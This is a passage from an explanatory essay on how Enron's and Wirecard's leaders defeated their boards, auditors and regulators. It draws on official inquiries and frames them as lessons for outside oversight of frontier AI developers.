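# How determined corporate leaders have defeated auditors, boards and regulators, and what it means for overseeing AI developers

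## Who is supposed to check a company's leaders

Corporate oversight is how people outside a company's management check what its managers do and what they report. Large companies need it because their managers mostly work with other people's money and often make products whose safety customers cannot judge. Shareholders, lenders and customers cannot inspect the company's books themselves, so they rely on a board of directors above the managers, an external auditor who examines the accounts, and regulators who act for the state.

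Leaders set on evading these checks have sometimes succeeded, in some cases for years. Official inquiries have closely documented five examples: the energy trader Enron, the payments company Wirecard, the carmaker Volkswagen, the blood-testing company Theranos and the aircraft maker Boeing. The same problem now arises with frontier AI developers, which build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. Outside checks on these developers are taking shape in 2026, and many of the proposals use auditors, boards and inspectors modeled on those in older industries. How much the proposals can achieve depends on what auditors, boards and inspectors can do in those industries.

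### The board and its audit committee

Shareholders elect the board of directors, usually from candidates the board itself has put forward, and the company pays the directors' fees. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a typical board reviews strategy, chooses the senior executives and sets their pay, evaluates the external auditor and oversees the financial statements. Directors owe the company duties of obedience (staying within the powers that its charter and the law give it), loyalty (putting its interests before their own) and care (being diligent and prudent). Under the "business judgment rule", which most US states follow, courts give directors wide discretion over decisions made in good faith unless there is evidence of fraud, gross negligence or other misconduct. Most listed companies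 also buy insurance that covers their directors' legal costs.

Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, gives each director the right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. In practice, outside directors meet a handful of times a year and read what management has prepared for them. A board that finds something wrong can order an investigation, hire outside lawyers and dismiss the chief executive. The power to dismiss is much weaker where the chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes, since whoever elects the directors can usually remove them too. Germany divides the work between two boards. A management board runs the company, and a supervisory board appoints the managers and oversees them. Shareholders, and in large companies also employees, elect the supervisory board.

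The audit committee is the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to make such committees a condition of trading on a stock exchange. The SEC did so in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, which requires the members to be independent of management. The committee, not the finance director, is directly responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the auditor, as the legal publisher Mondaq explained in *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. It must also have a channel for employees to complain anonymously about the accounts, and it can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. These rules bind only listed companies. A US company whose shares do not trade publicly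 needs no audit committee, and often no audit, unless its investors or lenders insist on one.

### The external auditor

An external auditor is an outside firm that gives an opinion on whether a company's statements can be relied on. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement called "auditee pays". The Project On Government Oversight, a US watchdog group, criticized the incentive this creates in *Accounting's Big Lie*.

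Auditors can ask for any record, question staff, watch a stock count and write to banks and customers, but they cannot force anyone to answer. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the audit standards that most countries outside the United States use, says in its *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) that searching for and seizing documents, and interrogating people, are legal powers of investigators and no part of an auditor's role. Auditors can withhold their signature, which is a serious threat to a listed company because it must file audited accounts every year. If an auditor cannot get enough evidence, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of US listed companies, requires the auditor to decline to give an opinion or to resign, a rule restated in its *AS 1000*.

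An auditor who finds signs of fraud must first report them inside the company. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US auditing standard on fraud, the auditor should report even a petty theft by a junior employee to a suitable level of management. If the fraud involves senior managers or materially distorts the accounts, the auditor should report it directly to the audit committee before signing the audit report.

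An auditor's warning about an illegal act must go through senior management and the board, the people it may be about, before it reaches the SEC. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and neither group corrects it, the auditor must report formally to the board, provided the failure is serious enough to change the audit opinion or justify resignation. Under the U.S. Code's *Audit requirements*, the board then has one business day to inform the SEC and must give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the board fails to do so, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. Few such reports reach the SEC, which estimated the added paperwork at five hours a year in total, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities*.

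### Regulators

Governments appoint the heads of regulatory agencies and fund the agencies through taxes or industry fees, so a company under inspection cannot dismiss its regulator. The SEC can compel a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath. It can also sue for penalties and ask a court to bar a person from running a listed company, though only prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The U.S. Code's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Corporate Responsibility* (2019) makes the PCAOB responsible for registering, inspecting and disciplining audit firms under the SEC's supervision.

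Regulators of aircraft, vehicle emissions and medical tests can often stop a company from selling a product by withholding approval, which is a stronger power than a fine. But every regulator is limited to the powers its statute gives it. A securities regulator can punish a false statement to investors about a machine but has no authority to decide whether the machine is safe. Regulators also have far fewer engineers and accountants than the industries they oversee, and most of what they read comes from the company.

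### What an audit promises

An auditor promises "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements as a whole are free of material misstatement, meaning a falsehood or omission large enough to matter to the people who use them. The PCAOB defines reasonable assurance in AS 1000 as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance", and gives no percentage. The promise covers both deliberate misstatements and honest mistakes, but not whether the company is well run or its products work, except where that changes the accounts.

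Auditors reach this assurance by testing part of the records, since a large company may book millions of transactions a year, too many to check by hand. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, lets auditors test every item, select particular ones (such as those above a certain sum or those that look odd), or draw a sample and judge the whole from it. If 2% of a company's invoices are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. But the auditor must also recognise a wrong invoice on seeing it. If the 2% are good forgeries, the auditor will accept the three or so that appear in the sample, and checking a larger sample would not help.

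Auditors mostly take documents at face value. The PCAOB acknowledges in AS 2401 that an audit rarely involves authenticating documents, and that auditors are not trained as experts in it. Until recently the international standard on fraud went further by stating that auditors "may accept records and documents as genuine" unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The IAASB cut that sentence from *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. Accounting firms objected that the cut might seem to make them responsible for authenticity. Regulators replied that the cut did not go far enough, because the same idea remained in the IAASB's general standard on how to conduct an audit.

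The regulators may yet get the change they wanted, because in August 2026 the IAASB proposed removing the words from the general standard too, according to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) by the AUASB, Australia's standard-setter. Comments are open until December 15. The practical change looks small. Auditors must still investigate when something makes them doubt a document, but they need not design tests to look for forgeries, and the new proposal would not have them consider the authenticity of every record. The IAASB also refused to ask auditors for a "suspicious mindset", because it wanted to keep ordinary audits distinct from forensic ones, which investigate suspected fraud. There is a fair case for this, since most documents at most companies are genuine, and a forensic examination of every company every year would cost a great deal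 to catch a few. But it leaves audits weakest against companies whose leaders are forging documents.

### Why override and forged outside evidence get through

The assumption that records are mostly genuine rests on two things. One is the company's own controls. For example, one employee orders the goods, another approves the invoice and a third makes the payment, so a dishonest clerk has to get past two colleagues. These controls don't protect against management override, in which senior managers bypass controls they are in charge of. A finance director can instruct all three employees, or change the figures without them at the end of the quarter. The IAASB therefore rates the risk of missing fraud by management as greater than the risk of missing fraud by employees.

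In every audit, auditors have to look for signs that managers have overridden the company's controls. The PCAOB requires them to test entries in the ledger, compare last year's estimates with what then happened, and examine the business purpose of any large and unusual transaction. Its standard AS 2401 lists typical signs of a suspicious entry, such as a round number, a seldom-used account, a posting after the books should have closed, or an entry made by somebody who does not normally make them. These tests catch careless people, but the list is public, and a finance director who has worked with auditors for twenty years knows it as well as they do.

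Auditors also rely on evidence from outside the company. The PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable independent source more reliable than the company's own records, and evidence that auditors obtain directly more reliable than evidence they receive second-hand. The standard example is third-party confirmation, in which an outsider, such as a bank, states a balance directly to the auditor. Managers can't override the bank's own controls, but they can give the auditor a false address for the bank, forge its reply or bribe the person who writes it. Such bribery is a form of collusion, and the PCAOB warns in AS 2401 that collusion may lead an auditor who has worked properly to find false evidence persuasive. Even a forged bank letter passed on by the company may deceive the auditor, although under AS 1105 auditors should now check whether the company has altered electronic documents it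 received from others, or test its controls over them.

So a company can receive a clean audit opinion despite a large fraud, either because someone at the audit firm broke a rule or even though no one did, and the opinion reads the same in both cases.

### Deceived, complicit or powerless

Checks on a company's leaders fail in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. In the invented examples below, a grain trader borrows money against 9,000 tonnes of wheat it does not have.

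**The checker is deceived.**

A silo has a false floor near the top, covered with a few inches of wheat. The auditor climbs up, looks in, sees wheat up to the brim and signs the accounts in good faith.

**The checker knows and goes along.**

The auditor knocks on the silo wall, hears that it is hollow and tells the finance director. The finance director brings up next year's audit contract, and the auditor then signs the audit report.

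**The checker knows and lacks the power to act.**

> A government inspector finds the false floor and reports it to her ministry. The law allows the ministry to check grain for pests but not to measure how much there is, so the trader goes on borrowing.

Better evidence would have helped the deceived auditor, because a probe pushed down through the wheat would have struck the floor. It would have made no difference to the auditor who already knew and went along. The remedy there is to change who hires auditors and what happens to one who knowingly signs a false statement. The inspector needed a different law, or someone with authority who would listen to her.

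Real failures are harder to sort. A checker who knew what was happening has good reason to claim afterwards to have been deceived, and one who had the power to act may say that the law prevented it. Some checkers avoid looking because they suspect what they would find. Several checkers of the same company can also fail in different ways at once, and the type of failure that did the most damage differs across the five cases. Working out how each checker failed requires evidence of what they had seen and when.

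Official inquiries can establish who knew what at a particular company, because investigators can read internal emails and question witnesses. Statistical studies of many frauds can show who tends to uncover them and how long it takes, at least for those that come to light. Mathematical models and experiments can show whether inspectors report differently when someone else chooses or pays them. The record of outside checks on AI developers covers only a few years, but it can show how much access and authority the checkers have had.

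## Enron's board and Arthur Andersen

Enron was a Houston energy company that began with gas pipelines and expanded into trading contracts for gas and electricity. By 2001 it was the seventh largest listed company in the United States, with reported revenue of more than $100 billion a year. On October 16, 2001, it announced large losses on deals with a partnership that its finance chief had managed, and on December 2 it filed for bankruptcy.

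Most of the evidence on Enron's board and its external auditor, Arthur Andersen, comes from two inquiries. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed more than a million pages and interviewed 13 past and present directors. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) gives the findings of a committee that Enron's board appointed. That committee could not compel anyone to talk, and Andersen did not let it interview the staff involved. Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee during the events, so Powers and Troubh alone wrote the parts that judge the board.

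### The finance chief's partnerships

Enron's trading business depended on a good credit rating, so its managers wanted the accounts to show little debt and steady profits. Steady profits were hard to achieve because Enron also owned stakes in young technology and energy companies and recorded many of them at market value each quarter, so any change in their value counted as a profit or loss.

Enron could improve its accounts by dealing with a special purpose entity, a company set up for one narrow task. Accounting rules let Enron treat such an entity as an outsider, and keep its debts off Enron's balance sheet, if an independent investor controlled it and invested at least 3% of the value of the entity's assets. That investment had to stay at risk throughout.

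Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, offered to supply the outside money through partnerships that he would manage and partly own. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a business that traded with Enron, unless the chief executive found that this would not harm the company. Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, waived the rule for the first partnership, LJM1, and asked the board to ratify his decision. The directors received the papers by fax three days before a telephone meeting in June 1999. In one hour they approved LJM1, a stock split, a new corporate jet and an investment in a Middle Eastern power plant. That October they approved a larger partnership, LJM2, which left Fastow able to buy assets from a company whose finances he ran.

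Andersen's staff disliked the plan from the start. One of the firm's accounting specialists wrote to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, that the idea was "terrible from a business point of view", and asked why any sane director would approve it. Duncan replied that he agreed, but instead of refusing to accept the arrangement, he told Fastow that Andersen would need the board's approval first. Andersen was therefore relying on the board, while the directors counted Andersen's review among their reasons for approving LJM2.

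### One Raptor, step by step

Enron's most damaging deals with LJM2 involved four entities called the Raptors, which Enron used to "hedge" its investments. In an ordinary hedge, an outsider agrees, for a fee, to cover the loss if an investment falls in value. Powers and colleagues traced how the first Raptor, Talon, worked differently.

In April 2000, LJM2 put $30 million in cash into Talon, and that money served as the independent 3%. Enron put in its own shares and rights to receive more, with a market value of about $537 million. Talon could not sell the shares for three years, so Enron valued them about 35% below the market price.

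Fastow's partnership, LJM2, got its money back before Talon hedged anything. Under an unwritten understanding, Talon would write no hedges until LJM2 had received $41 million or a 30% annual return, whichever was greater. To fund this, Enron paid Talon $41 million for an option to sell it 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50 each. Enron's shares were then trading at $68, so Enron was betting that its own share price would fall steeply. Talon could not have honored the option in full if the price had dropped below about $47. The two sides settled the option early, in August, and Talon paid LJM2 the $41 million. LJM2 had recovered its $30 million and made an $11 million profit in under four months, but Enron still treated the original $30 million as money at risk in its accounts.

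The hedging began only after that. One of the investments was a stake in Avici Systems, a technology company whose shares peaked at $162.50 on August 3, 2000. Fastow signed for Talon and Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, signed for Enron. They agreed on the hedge in about mid-September, when Avici stood at $95.50, but dated it August 3. By the end of the quarter the price was $95. Because of the false date, Talon owed Enron nearly $75 million instead of well under $1 million.

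Enron reported a $75 million loss on Avici and an offsetting $75 million gain from Talon. But Talon had almost nothing to pay with except Enron's own shares. Once LJM2 had received its return, Enron was also entitled to all of Talon's further earnings. So every dollar Talon paid Enron on the hedge was a dollar Enron had put in or would have collected anyway.

| | No hedge | Hedge with an independent bank | Hedge with Talon |
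|---|---|---|---|
| Change in value of the Avici stake | −$75 million | −$75 million | −$75 million |
| Payment due on the hedge | none | $75 million | $75 million |
| Effect on Enron's reported profit | −$75 million | none | none |
| Source of the payment | none | the bank's money | Enron's own shares |
| Real effect on Enron's shareholders, before fees | −$75 million | none | −$75 million |

The arrangement could hide losses only while Enron's share price held up. If the investments and Enron's shares fell together, Talon would owe more and have less to pay with. Enron had promised to give the Raptors more shares if that happened, so it had not really passed its risk to someone else. In April 2001, with Enron's shares at about $60, the finance committee received a chart showing what would happen if the price fell to $40 and the Raptors' own assets became worthless. For three of the Raptors,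 Enron would have had to produce about 35 million shares, worth $1.4 billion at the lower price.

The directors had received strong hints a year earlier. The slides for the first Raptor listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first of three risks. Enron's corporate secretary wrote on her copy, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility" (swings in reported profit and loss). The board approved the deal the next day.

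From July 2000 to September 2001, Enron reported pre-tax profits of $1.5 billion, excluding the cost of closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, the figure would have been $429 million. In the last quarter of 2000, they turned a loss of $176 million into a profit of $286 million.

### How the safeguards failed

The board knew that Fastow's two roles conflicted and relied on a growing list of controls to contain the problem. By October 2000, Causey, the chief risk officer Richard Buy and the president Jeffrey Skilling were all supposed to approve every deal with the partnerships. The audit committee was to review the deals once a year and the finance committee once a quarter. The compensation committee was to find out how much Fastow was earning from the partnerships.

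Causey mainly checked that the right employees had signed, and Buy looked at Enron's risk exposure. Neither judged whether the deals were fair to Enron. Skilling later testified that he had not been required to approve the deals. The approval form came with the compliance boxes already ticked. In at least 13 deals, the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow. Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, said he told Skilling in March 2000 that Fastow was pressuring employees who bargained against LJM. Skilling disputed parts of McMahon's account, and McMahon soon moved to another job in the company.

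The directors' reviews were thin. In February 2000, Causey gave the audit committee a one-page list of eight of the ten deals, each described in ten words or fewer, and the committee spent 15 to 30 minutes on it. The next year's list left out cases in which Enron had bought back assets it had "sold" to LJM. Those buybacks might have led the directors to ask whether the sales were real. No member asked to see an approval form, though most of the forms were only a few pages long. The finance committee did one quarterly review and then stopped.

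Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, twice asked Enron's pay officer for the outside income of all senior executives. He did not name Fastow, because he wanted to avoid office gossip. She did not supply the figures, and he let the matter drop. A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported on Fastow's profits, LeMaistre telephoned him and read from a polite script that Enron's general counsel had written. Fastow admitted receiving $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day.

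Stricter reviews would have caught some of this, but the controls mostly tested whether Enron was getting a fair price. Powers and colleagues doubted that Enron was really selling anything in the Raptors and several other deals, and checking the price could not reveal whether it was.

### What Andersen knew

On February 7, 1999, Duncan and three other Andersen partners met Enron's audit committee in London. They handed out a one-page sheet covering four areas of Enron's accounting, each with at least one rating of "H", for high risk. On his own copy, Duncan had written that Andersen was "on board" with all the practices but that many "push limits". Another partner at the meeting confirmed to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, through his lawyer, that Duncan had told the audit committee this. Andersen's staff gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

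Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman and a former accounting professor, did not remember the phrase. He recalled that when directors asked Andersen in private about the deals, it usually said it was comfortable with them. Both sides had reasons to remember the meeting as they did, since the directors faced lawsuits and Andersen, by the time of the Senate hearing in May 2002, was on trial and stood to gain from having given a warning. The directors did receive the sheet of ratings, which settles part of the dispute. But Andersen recommended no change and approved the accounts every year, and no director objected or asked for a second opinion.

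Andersen's partners were blunter inside the firm. They put Enron in the "maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000, and one of their comments read "Form over substance transactions". On February 5, 2001, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, his earnings from LJM and how aggressively Enron structured its deals. They decided to keep Enron because Andersen seemed to have the right people and procedures to manage the risk. About a week later, Duncan told Enron's audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the LJM disclosures for adequacy and would give a clean opinion.

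Carl Bass, a senior partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, was one of the people who might have managed that risk. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed him from his role overseeing the Enron work. The directors said they knew nothing about this. They had offered Andersen sessions without Enron's managers present, but no member of the audit committee had ever telephoned the firm. When a senator asked Jaedicke whether an auditor had ever confessed to being too close to management, he replied that such auditors "would not last very long".

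Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. It also paid the firm about $1.3 million to help design and revise the Raptors, which Andersen then audited. A partner who challenged the Raptors would have been criticizing colleagues' work and risking both the audit and consulting fees.

By December 2000, two of the Raptors owed Enron more than they could pay. To avoid reporting a loss, Enron had all four Raptors guarantee each other's debts for 45 days, across the end of the year. In a memorandum in Andersen's files, the firm's Houston team recorded that it had consulted two partners in Chicago about this. Powers and colleagues also found an amended version, dated October 12, 2001, according to which the Chicago partners had advised that the guarantee was not a permissible way to avoid the loss. If the amended version is correct,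 the Houston team overrode the firm's own experts and left their objection out of the file until Enron was close to collapse.

### The Watkins letter

Skilling, who had become chief executive in February 2001, resigned suddenly on August 14. Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, then sent Lay an unsigned one-page letter. She wrote that she was "incredibly nervous" that Enron would collapse in accounting scandals, and singled out the Raptors. A week later she identified herself, met with Lay for an hour to explain her concerns, and gave him a longer version of the letter.

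Lay found the letter alarming and passed it to Enron's general counsel, James Derrick. The two men chose Vinson & Elkins, Enron's regular law firm, to look into it, although the firm had prepared documents for the Raptors. Watkins pointed out this conflict to Lay. Derrick and the firm agreed that its lawyers would not question Andersen's accounting advice or examine individual LJM deals in detail. The lawyers interviewed eight Enron officers, two Andersen partners and Watkins.

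The lawyers reported that nobody they interviewed could name a deal that was against Enron's interests. They found the accounting "creative and aggressive" but saw no need for a wider investigation by independent lawyers or auditors. They did warn that the Raptors' "bad cosmetics" could lead to lawsuits. Powers and colleagues judged that the scope of the lawyers' inquiry had largely determined its result, because their own investigation had found the worst problems only by studying individual deals with the help of accountants.

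Enron's outside directors, who did not work for the company, heard about the letter on October 8, 2001, eight weeks after Lay had received it. According to their interviews with the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Enron's officers told them that an anonymous employee had raised concerns about LJM, and the lawyers then said they had found nothing worth pursuing. Nobody mentioned the Raptors in this discussion, and Lay, who was present, did not add what he knew. None of the directors saw the letter or asked who had written it. At the same meeting, managers told them that closing the Raptors would cost about $800 million in earnings, and most left thinking the company was still on track. Eight days later, Enron announced a charge of $544 million after tax and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, most of which corrected an accounting error that Andersen had approved.

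### The SEC

Enron's public annual reports for 1999 and 2000 included footnotes on LJM. These disclosed that a senior officer ran partnerships that traded with Enron, but were so obscure that the deals were almost impossible to follow. The SEC had the power to demand an explanation and to make Enron correct its accounts. But it reviewed only a fraction of the filings it received, and did not review Enron's annual reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000 before the company began to collapse.

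Like the SEC, stock analysts and credit rating agencies missed the danger at Enron, even though they followed the company closely. The chairman of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* inquiry called the result "systemic and catastrophic failure". An SEC review might not have exposed the Raptors, since Enron and Andersen could have given the SEC the same assurances they gave the board. But they would have had trouble satisfying a reviewer who asked why Enron was buying an option against its own shares.

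### Whether the directors were deceived

All 13 directors interviewed by Senate investigators denied that the board had failed. John Duncan, who had chaired the executive committee, testified that the managers had not told the truth and that Andersen had known of the problems and kept quiet. Winokur called a directorship a "part-time job" and said directors could not be blamed for problems that others had hidden from them.

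Enron's managers did withhold important information from the board. They never told it about the third Raptor, which was backed by shares in the same company whose losses it was supposed to cover. In March 2001, when the Raptors fell $504 million short, managers promised them more Enron shares and reported a loss of only $36.6 million, again without telling the board. Fastow told the finance committee in May 2000 that LJM2 expected to earn about 18% a year, but in October he showed LJM2's investors a projection of 51%. Powers and Troubh did not blame the directors for what managers had withheld.

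The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that much of what was wrong at Enron had not been concealed. The board had waived the conflict rule for Fastow, approved three Raptors and received the high-risk ratings. In October 2000 it learned that $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets was off its balance sheet. Directors heard in a single presentation that LJM2 had brought Enron $2 billion in cash flow within six months and that Fastow spent three hours a week on it, but none asked how both could be true. The subcommittee also pointed to the directors' ties to Enron, which paid each of them about $350,000 a year, more than twice the average at large US companies. One member of the audit committee received an additional $72,000 for consulting, and another director received $493,914.

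On the most important decisions, the board fits the pattern of a checker who knows and goes along. It had the power to stop Fastow and knew enough to do so, although Powers and Troubh thought that many directors did not understand the deals they approved. Those directors could have said so and hired their own accountant. Managers later deceived the board about the third Raptor, the March 2001 rescue and the Watkins letter, and these deceptions prolonged a scheme that the board had already allowed.

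Andersen is the clearer case of complicity. Its partners helped build Enron's financial structures, rated Enron as a maximum-risk client and kept signing off on its accounts. The SEC fits none of the three patterns well, because it had the authority and some of the evidence but did not read Enron's reports in time.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the end of Andersen

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after the telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, revealed a multibillion-dollar fraud. The act created the PCAOB to oversee audit firms, which until then had mostly reviewed each other. Deloitte & Touche had reviewed Andersen in late 2001, including its Houston office, but did not look at the Enron audit. CBS News' *Wall Street Watchdogs Get An 'F'* reported that House Democrats accused the SEC of rejecting the pension fund director John Biggs as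 the PCAOB's first head amid opposition from Republicans and industry. The SEC's eventual choice, William Webster, resigned within weeks over his past work on the audit committee of a company facing fraud claims. Despite this poor start, the PCAOB has become a model for some proposals to oversee AI developers.

Several other provisions answer particular failures at Enron:

- Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting, including internal audit work, to the listed companies they audit, and the lead partner must change every five years.
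- Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts, and face up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying false ones.
- Listed companies may not make personal loans to their executives. Lay had drawn $77 million in a year from a company credit line and repaid it in Enron shares, which delayed public disclosure of what were in effect share sales.
- The SEC must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years.
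- Employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud have legal protection against retaliation.

Together with the rules on audit committees, these changes make it harder for an auditor to go along with a client and easier for an employee like Watkins to take concerns to someone other than the chief executive. They do less to help an auditor whom managers are deceiving, and the company still pays for its audit.

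Andersen collapsed before it could work under the new rules. In October and November 2001, as the SEC began asking questions, Andersen staff destroyed large quantities of Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies that August, and most of its 85,000 employees worldwide moved to other firms or lost their jobs. All its clients had to find new auditors at about the same time, which later helped researchers estimate how much fraud goes undetected.

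In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen's staff knew they were doing wrong, or that they had a particular official proceeding in mind when they destroyed the papers. Prosecutors did not try the firm again. The case did not concern the quality of the audits, but the bankruptcy court's examiner had addressed that in *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003). He found enough evidence for a court to conclude that Andersen had been negligent and had helped Enron's officers to breach their duties to the company.

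## Wirecard's auditor and the German regulators

Wirecard was a payments company based near Munich. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies. On June 22, 2020, it announced that €1.9 billion was missing from its escrow accounts, where a trustee was supposed to hold cash for it. It filed for insolvency three days later. Its auditor, EY, had approved its annual financial statements for about a decade.

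Most of the evidence comes from three inquiries. The accounting firm KPMG investigated Wirecard for its supervisory board and published *Über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020) two months before the company collapsed. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags*, usually called the Wambach report after its lead investigator, examined EY's audit files for a committee of the German parliament in 2021. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national securities regulators in the EU, reviewed the German regulators in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020).

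### A business run through three partners

A shop that takes card payments needs an acquirer, a bank or licensed firm that collects the money from the card networks and passes it on. Wirecard used its own bank as the acquirer for part of its business. For another part, it claimed to find and look after the customers while outside companies processed the payments, an arrangement it called third-party acquiring. Three partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, accounted for most of the third-party business.

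Suppose the customers of one partner paid €10 million in fees and the partner kept €6 million as its commission. Wirecard would record €10 million in revenue, €6 million in costs and €4 million that the partner owed it. Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses from refunded payments and card network fines, and it backed the promise with cash in escrow. So the partner would pay the €4 million to a trustee in Singapore, who would hold it as security. Wirecard could report a profit and a growing cash balance without receiving any money itself.

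KPMG found bank statements confirming that the partners paid €85 million into accounts at Wirecard's own bank from 2016 to 2018. Wirecard's books showed another €1 billion or so going into escrow, but no bank statements supported this.

The revenue was as hard to check as the cash. The partners held the payment records for 2016 and 2017, and Wirecard had no copies. Each quarter the partners emailed Wirecard a statement of what they had processed. Wirecard's staff compared the totals with figures from the partners' own systems, accepted differences of up to 5% and kept screenshots. Nobody at Wirecard appears to have checked individual payments.

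The size of the profits from the three partners was a warning. In April and May 2019 the *Financial Times* published figures from internal Wirecard spreadsheets, which KPMG later quoted. According to these figures, the partners produced about half of Wirecard's revenue and 95% of its operating profit before depreciation in 2016. The Dubai partner handled €4.2 billion of payments and brought in €173 million of that profit, or about 4 cents per euro, while the rest of Wirecard's business earned about 0.2 cents per euro. EY had access to the company's books and could have made the same comparison years earlier.

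### What EY accepted as proof of the cash

Up to €1 billion of the money was said to be at OCBC, a Singapore bank. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY had not asked OCBC to confirm the balance during its audits for 2016 to 2018, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. KPMG received only the trustee's letters as evidence of the balances for those years. By the time KPMG asked for more, the trustee had ended its contract and stopped replying to Wirecard.

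The trustee only reported on the cash, which the bank held, if there was any. The trustee's letters looked like third-party confirmation because it was an outsider, but a dishonest trustee was enough to defeat the check. Prosecutors in Singapore later charged the director of the trustee firm with falsifying such letters.

If the accounts were in the trustee's name, OCBC might have refused to discuss them with EY, Wirecard's auditor. EY could then have asked the trustee to authorize a reply and treated a refusal as a reason to withhold its opinion. A truthful reply from OCBC would have shown that the money was not there.

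In late 2019, the Singapore trustee resigned and recommended a law firm in the Philippines as its successor, and the money supposedly moved to two banks there. KPMG asked for evidence that Wirecard had checked whether the new trustee was reliable, and received none. The management board's resolution appointing the firm was dated February 20, 2020, three months after the firm had taken over as trustee.

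In March 2020, EY received letters confirming the balances. Unlike the trustee's letters, these appeared to come from the two Philippine banks themselves. KPMG still would not rely on them. It wanted a direct reply from the department at each bank that normally handled such requests and had no connection to the client. The pandemic delayed the replies beyond KPMG's deadline.

That precaution proved right in June, when the banks, BDO and BPI, disowned the letters and said Wirecard was not a customer. Junior bank employees appeared to have helped produce them. A confirmation is therefore much more reliable if the auditor finds the bank's address independently and writes to its head office than if the client or trustee arranges the reply. EY told BaFin, the German financial regulator, that the confirmations were false, and BaFin alerted prosecutors on June 18. Wirecard was insolvent a week later.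 It is less certain that a request to OCBC in 2016 would have worked as well, because the people behind the scheme might have found a helper there too.

### The warnings EY received

EY had heard allegations of fraud long before 2020. In 2015 Wirecard bought a group of payment businesses in India from a fund that had recently bought them for a fraction of what Wirecard paid. In 2016 an EY employee passed on claims that senior Wirecard managers might have a hidden interest in the fund, and that one of them had offered a local auditor a bribe.

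EY's forensic specialists opened an investigation called Project Ring. In March 2017, EY warned that it might not give Wirecard's 2016 accounts a clean opinion because it was still waiting for evidence from management. It issued a clean opinion in early April. Project Ring ended in 2018 without resolving the main allegation.

Rödl & Partner had one month to study how EY had handled such warnings. Four investigators, led by Martin Wambach, read the audit files on sealed laptops in EY's Berlin office. They worked there on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. and had to leave their phones at reception. They applied the profession's rule "not documented, not done", so they gave EY no credit for work missing from its files. They concentrated on the audits for 2014 to 2016 and did not judge any audit as a whole.

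Wambach's team found that EY had studied the third-party business intensively and described it at length in its working papers for 2015. EY's weakness, then, was in testing whether the business was real. In a 2021 report on the team's conclusions, the *Financial Times* wrote that EY had missed indicators of fraud and relied on executives' verbal assurances on important points.

In January 2019, the *Financial Times* reported new allegations that Wirecard staff in Singapore had backdated contracts and inflated sales. EY carried out what it called "extended audit procedures" there, then again gave the company a clean opinion, this time on its 2018 accounts.

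EY said the fraud was elaborate and had deceived auditors as well as investors. There is no evidence against EY comparable to the evidence against Arthur Andersen at Enron. EY seems to have been deceived, but it had been warned repeatedly and did not take the simplest step to protect itself.

### KPMG's special investigation

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG on October 31, 2019, two weeks after the *Financial Times* published more internal documents. The newspaper had also contacted 34 supposed customers of the Dubai partner and found signs that some of the business was implausible.

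KPMG could ask for anything but could not force Wirecard or its partners to cooperate. Some documents arrived months late, others never came, and managers repeatedly postponed interviews. Wirecard said its management board kept no minutes. Nearly all the documents were electronic copies, so KPMG could not tell whether they were genuine. The management board signed a statement that its information on the escrow accounts was complete, but never gave KPMG the final statement it wanted, covering the whole investigation.

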